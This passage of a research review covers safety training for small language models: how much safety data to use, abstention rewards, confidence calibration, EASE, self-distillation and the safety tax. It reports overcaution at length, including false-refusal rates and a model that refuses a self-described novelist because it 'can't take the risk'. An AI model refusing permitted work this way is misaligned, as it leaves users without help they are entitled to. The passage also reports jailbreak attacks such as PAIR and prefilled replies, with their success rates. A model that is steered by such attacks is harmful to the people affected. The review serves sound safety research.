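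The 5,406 safety pairs were 21% of the examples across both stages, well above the 9% in the fixed-share example, but they didn't protect the models because the harmless data came last. By contrast, Yong and Bach restored refusal in a 7B reasoning model by mixing 50 safety examples into 1,000 reasoning examples, a share of about 5%. The methods and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that including safety data in the final stage may matter more than its share of all training.

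Safety data may also need to grow with the variety of a model's capabilities rather than with the number of capability examples. Meta found that safety training in English didn't carry over reliably to other languages, so it collected data for each one. It also added examples to protect against attacks that fill a long prompt with demonstrations of unsafe behavior. Training on ten times as many mathematics problems probably creates few new ways to misuse a model, whereas supporting a new language can create many.

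### Safety data in pretraining

All of these rules concern training after a model has learned to predict text. A developer could instead add safety material to the pretraining data, such as explanations of why certain requests are harmful. The model would then learn from it alongside everything else, before instruction tuning begins.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters for refusal. Among the 1B models that Chang and colleagues trained, the pretraining mixture explained about half of the variance in refusal failures. A student distilled from SafeLM-1.7B also kept more of its refusal through later training than an undistilled copy did. This is only indirect evidence, because the student learned from SafeLM's predictions rather than from safety pretraining of its own.

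Removing harmful text from pretraining data does not add safety material, and it may make later safety training harder. Meta filtered Llama 2's pretraining data only lightly and observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. A model trained on hateful text may be better at recognizing it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that models learn to recognize harmful content during pretraining, and that safety examples mainly need to teach them where the boundary lies.

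Adding safety data during pretraining takes much more text than adding it during instruction tuning. One thousand safety examples of 200 tokens each would make up about one part in 110 million of LFM3's 22 trillion pretraining tokens, and a 0.1% share would require 22 billion tokens. A developer would probably have to generate most of this text with another model or repeat it many times. For a small model, it would also take the place of text about other subjects. This option is mainly open to companies that pretrain their own models, since a developer who starts from someone else's model can add safety data only after pretraining.

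### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies model size, capability data and safety data independently. Meta's Llama 2 experiment changed the safety data but not the helpful data, and its Llama 3 experiment compared mixes at only two model sizes. Guan and colleagues varied the amount of safety data at only one model size, and Li and colleagues worked with models of similar size.

A direct test could use one model family at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million helpful examples and 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 safety examples. Training each of the 27 combinations three times, to average out chance differences, would take 81 runs.

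Researchers could summarize the results with an equation such as

log-odds of an unsafe answer = a − b · ln S + g · ln H − d · ln N

where N is the number of parameters and a, b, g and d are numbers estimated from the runs. If more safety data helps, b is positive. Under the fixed-number rule, g and d would be about zero, because neither extra helpful data nor model size would change the number of safety examples needed. Under the fixed-share rule, g would equal b and d would be about zero, so that only the ratio of S to H mattered. Under the size-dependent rule, g would again equal b but d would be positive, and the ratio needed for a given level of safety would fall with size in proportion to N^(−d/b).

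The same analysis should cover false refusals. The form of the safety examples and the proportion of look-alikes would have to stay the same in every run. Otherwise, an effect of the data's quality could be mistaken for an effect of its quantity. Half of the runs could mix the safety data with the helpful data and half could put it in a final stage, which would double the total to 162 runs. Retesting every model after the same harmless fine-tuning would show whether the effects of safety training last longer when there is more safety data.

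## Whether caution can be added to a small model without loss of ability

More safety data can make a small model refuse more harmful requests, but developers also need the model to stay useful. Whether it can do both tests the capability view. If training can make a 3-billion-parameter model as cautious as a much larger one with little loss of usefulness, then size wasn't the limit, and the developer's priorities are a better explanation. The capability view gains support if the added caution greatly reduces the model's skill, makes it refuse questions it should answer, or weakens on tests unlike the training data.

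### Abstaining when a question has no answer

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to decline questions that have no answer and to explain what is missing. One such question asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on a set in which about 30% of the questions had no answer. The table shows the rewards, except for a point that any correctly formatted reply earns.

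| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | Right answer | 1 |
| Has an answer | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Has an answer | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Has no answer | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Has no answer | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Has no answer | Any answer | 0 |

When a question has an answer, a wrong guess scores better than "I don't know". Suppose the model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable, would be right half the time if it is answerable, and can always explain what is missing if it isn't. Answering then earns 0.5(1 − u) on average and abstaining earns u − (1 − u), so abstaining is better only when u is above 60%. The training therefore teaches the model to spot unanswerable questions, but not to say "I don't know" when it lacks an obscure fact.

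The next table shows results on about 2,900 questions. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered plus the share of answerable ones that it declined. As before, random abstention would give 100%.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 109.4% |
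| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 52.3% |
| Same training without unanswerable questions (3B) | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 52.5% |

Abstain-R1 separates answerable from unanswerable questions about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which is some 200 times its size. It also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, against 50.1% for DeepSeek-V3. But in this comparison the larger models had no training or examples for the task. Five examples in the prompt gave the original 3B model most of the same improvement, and the 32B model, also given examples, did better than Abstain-R1.

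Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 kept its ability on answerable questions, because its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. A fairer comparison is with a model trained the same way but without the unanswerable questions, which scored 67.5%. By that standard, abstention lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Abstain-R1's rate of declining answerable questions was about 20 percentage points higher than that model's, and it would have got roughly half of those extra questions right if its other answers had stayed the same.

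Liang and colleagues also trained a version on DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning for the reinforcement learning questions. It had the lowest sum of errors of all, at 45.7%, but only 47.1% accuracy. This is evidence against the strongest form of the distillation view, since a student trained on a teacher's text can learn to abstain if the text includes abstentions.

The main test draws on the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, and the gains were much smaller on unfamiliar questions. On another test, Abstain-QA, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. The sum of errors fell from 85.3% to 76.7%, still higher than the 73.3% for the 7B Qwen model without this fine-tuning.

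### Abstaining when the model doesn't know

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied answerable questions whose answers the model may not know. Their main experiments used Qwen3-14B, which is above the limit for small models. They rescaled the scoring rule described earlier so that a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0, which makes τ the confidence threshold for answering.

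They compared two approaches. One used reinforcement learning with this score to teach the model itself when to abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a second version of it, called a selector, to estimate the chance that a proposed answer to a question is right. The system shows the answer only if the estimate is above τ. The table shows average results across τ values of 0.65 and 0.85.

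| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
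| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and got fewer of them wrong. The reinforcement learning versions made far fewer mistakes than the original model but scored worse than the filter. The differences among them were too inconsistent to tell which was best.

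In reinforcement learning, the training signal for each reply is its reward minus the average reward of the model's other replies to the same question. If all eight replies attempt an answer, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the signals unchanged. A model that never tries "I don't know" therefore can't learn from a heavier penalty for mistakes.

On NQ-Open, a factual test from a different source, every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUC of 0.787, down from 0.852 on TriviaQA), but its estimates, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for the new questions. Strict grading also lowered the scores by rejecting some correct answers that were worded differently. Correcting the graded sample brought the selector's score to −0.004,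 indistinguishable from zero.

In an earlier round of the study, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B also learned to abstain through reinforcement learning. Both did far better than versions rewarded only for right answers, but neither scored above zero on either test. Qwen3-14B scored above zero on TriviaQA, but the models' starting points differed, so size may not fully explain the gap. A selector might help a small model more, but it would add a second step to every answer on a phone.

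### Stating how sure the model is

A model can also be trained to state its confidence with each answer. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) does this without a separate teacher. The model answers each training question 100 times, and the researchers group the answers that mean the same thing. If 80 of the 100 agree, the raw confidence is 80%. The researchers then check the answers and adjust the confidence to match how often they are right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 60% of the time, their confidence becomes 60%. The researchers convert these numbers into five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tune the model to add the matching phrase to each answer.

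| Model and test | AUC, asked for its confidence | AUC, after training | Accuracy, asked for its confidence | Accuracy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, social situations | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B, social situations | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

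Discrimination improved in all four cases, which label smoothing probably can't achieve, and it improved more in the 3B model than in the 8B one. But accuracy fell in all four cases, and more in the 3B model. The size of the 3B model's drop is uncertain, because the untrained model's accuracy on MMLU was only 51.1% with a prompt that didn't ask for confidence.

The method works less well if the model has already trained on the questions used to estimate its confidence. In that case, ordinary token probabilities ranked a T5 model's answers slightly better than the trained phrases did (0.892 compared with 0.873). Developers of small models may struggle to find questions the model hasn't seen, since pretraining covers trillions of tokens. Adding wrong answers with low-confidence labels can also reduce accuracy. In another T5 model, adding two per question raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.751 but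 cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.9%, presumably because the model learned some of the wrong answers.

Hager and colleagues left tests on new subjects to future work. A method based on a similar idea, which replaces a model's stated confidence with its success rate, transferred poorly between science and tool use, so their method would need to be tested separately on unfamiliar subjects.

### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

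Researchers call the loss of ability that comes with training a model to refuse the safety tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) restored refusal in reasoning models with two kinds of safety data, and both made the models worse at reasoning. Training on short refusals made the models safer than training on examples with long reasoning, but it also reduced their accuracy more. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), fixes have reduced these losses but not eliminated them.

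EASE, a method from Shi and colleagues that has small models reason only about suspected jailbreaks, keeps the loss of ability small. In the first of its two training phases, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 acts as the teacher. It receives 10,000 harmful requests, along with the safety rules for each type of request, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. The small model then trains on the reasoning and replies without seeing the rules, so it has to learn them from the examples.

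After the first phase, the model reasons about everything, even when it only has to choose the best ending for a sentence. The second phase corrects that. The researchers test the original small model on 10,000 jailbreaks and pick 1,500 that succeed. They train the model to reason about those, and to reply without reasoning to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones.

| Model | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks: original, refusal training, EASE | Mathematics score: original, refusal training, EASE |
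|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8%, 23.3%, 6.9% | 63.8%, 63.0%, 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7%, 18.5%, 5.4% | 76.0%, 74.2%, 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5%, 12.7%, 3.4% | 70.2%, 66.2%, 69.8% |

The reported 17% reduction is in percentage points. EASE cut unsafe answers to these jailbreaks by about 70% relative to refusal training. No model lost more than 1.1 points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. The 90% saving in computation comes from short common-sense questions, where replies were about 31 tokens long, compared with about 317 for a method that always reasons. On mathematics problems, which need long answers, the saving was 15% to 33%.

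EASE also did well against unfamiliar attacks. The jailbreaks in the table come from the same collection as the training examples, but the paper also tests EASE against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. PAIR succeeded 36% to 42% of the time without EASE and at most 2% of the time with it, though this test had only 50 requests.

Shi and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. The direct answers in the second phase are for ordinary tasks, and the training data has no category for harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. In a published example, a user who claims to be a novelist asks for a threatening letter. The model's reasoning includes the possibility that the user may be sincere, but it refuses because it "can't take the risk", and the same reasoning would lead it to refuse a real novelist.

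#### Which teachers work best

Shi and colleagues found that reasoning models taught safety better than ordinary language models did, and that smaller reasoning models taught it better than larger ones. They suggest that a 1.5B student can't follow a very capable teacher's reasoning. But a 7B teacher was too weak, even after the researchers filtered out its harmful replies. These comparisons used one student and 250 test prompts, so small differences between teachers could be due to chance.

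Pathmanathan and Huang, who tested more teachers and students, found no such simple pattern, but they did find that students lost more of their general ability when their teachers were weak. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its score after training on reasoning from a 1.5B model. A developer who chooses a small teacher for better safety therefore needs to check that the student can still do other tasks.

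### Using the model as its own teacher

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoided having to choose a teacher by using on-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the student. With each request, the copy also receives an instruction to refuse if the request is harmful and to answer helpfully if it is harmless. The student, which writes the replies, sees only the request. The researchers wrote 30 candidate refusal instructions with the help of a language model and kept the one that most often turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

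The copy mainly corrects the first 10 or so tokens, where a reply begins with "Sure" or "I can't". Training on finished replies affects the whole text, including parts that have little to do with safety. This difference may be why the new method disturbs other skills less.

Each table cell shows the results before and after training. The figures for unsafe answers are averages over three tests, and those for false refusals are averages over two.

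| Model | Unsafe answers | False refusals | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9%, 15.4% | 1.7%, 6.4% | 75.7%, 64.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2%, 3.9% | 0.2%, 11.9% | 91.3%, 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3%, 1.9% | 0.8%, 6.2% | 97.0%, 96.4% |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 73.3%, 32.3% | 0.7%, 6.3% | 84.5%, 83.8% |
| R1 student, 8B | 54.8%, 8.8% | 0.3%, 4.1% | 89.7%, 88.1% |

Unsafe answers fell far more than false refusals rose, so all five models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. False refusals still rose in every model. The frozen copy's instruction indicates whether a request is harmful, but the student has to infer this. When it can't, training makes it more likely to refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

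Fu and colleagues compare their method with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains a model on its own finished refusals. They report the largest gains over ThinkSafe for the two smallest models tested. On a combined safety score, the gains were 8.85 points for the 1.5B student of R1 and 5.49 points for Qwen3-0.6B. Much of the advantage came from fewer false refusals. On one set of harmless prompts, Qwen3-0.6B refused 24.4% after ThinkSafe and 7.6% after the new method.

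In the Qwen3 family, larger models lost fewer points in mathematics relative to the original models, with drops of 11.6 at 0.6B, 3.9 at 1.7B and 0.6 at 8B. An average over five tests partly hides this, because coding scores rose in the two larger models. The R1 students don't follow the pattern, since the 1.5B model lost less than the 8B one. Still, the smallest model lost the most, as the capability view predicts.

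Results on unfamiliar attacks were mixed. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, the attack's success rate fell from 51.2% to 2.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and to zero for the two larger Qwen models. PAIR still succeeded 33.8% of the time against the 0.6B model, 17.2% against the 1.7B and 12.8% against the 8B. In every model except Qwen3-8B, 96% or more of the harmful requests succeeded with at least one jailbreak from a large set written by people. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 62%.

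### Protecting reasoning directly

A developer can also change the training so that safety updates don't undo reasoning skill. One repair in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead adjust each update. Let gₛ be the gradient for safety, which gives the direction in which safety training would move the parameters, and gᵣ the gradient for reasoning. If the two conflict, the method replaces gₛ with

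gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

which removes the part that works against reasoning. For example, if gₛ is (1, −1) and gᵣ is (0, 1), the safety update becomes (1, 0). For small enough steps, the safety update then does no harm to performance on the reasoning tasks used in training.

The method largely preserved the models' abilities. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a 1.5B model distilled from R1 and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7B one. But the method does not protect against false refusals, as the 7B model's results show.

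| 7B model | Unsafe answers | False refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.3% | 4.7% | 53.0% |
| Trained without harmless look-alikes | 1.0% | 47.7% | 48.7% |
| Trained with harmless look-alikes | 4.0% | 22.3% | 26.3% |

Without the look-alikes, the sum barely changed, so most of the apparent gain in safety was greater reluctance to answer. With them, the model judged requests much better than before, but it still refused more than one in five harmless prompts. The 7B safety figures in the paper's main comparison match the version without look-alikes. The reasoning scores probably come from that version too, in which case they don't show whether the version with look-alikes kept its reasoning ability.

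### Old habits after safety training

Teaching a model to reason about safety doesn't erase its earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their student models' answers with what the original models would have written. The unsafe answers were closer to the original models than the safe ones were, in both token probabilities and internal activations, and this was still true after reinforcement learning.

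The students were also inconsistent. When they gave an unsafe answer to a request, they often gave safe answers to it on other attempts, so a user who keeps trying has a good chance of getting an unsafe answer even from a model that usually refuses.

Pathmanathan and Huang based a partial remedy on the same finding. The student generates eight answers, and the system picks the one whose activations differ most from the original model's. This cut unsafe answers by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but it lowered mathematics scores by 7.6% and knowledge scores by 11.4%. Generating eight answers to every request would also be slow on a phone.

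Their results against PAIR suggest that very small models may benefit less from safety reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. The two models had different teachers and come from different families, so size may not be the cause. EASE cut the success rate of the same kind of attack on Llama 3.2 3B from 36% to zero, so models of 3 billion parameters are probably not too small to learn to resist it. At 1 billion parameters and below, the remaining unsafe answers and the 0.6B model's loss in mathematics suggest that size does limit how much caution a developer can add without loss of ability.
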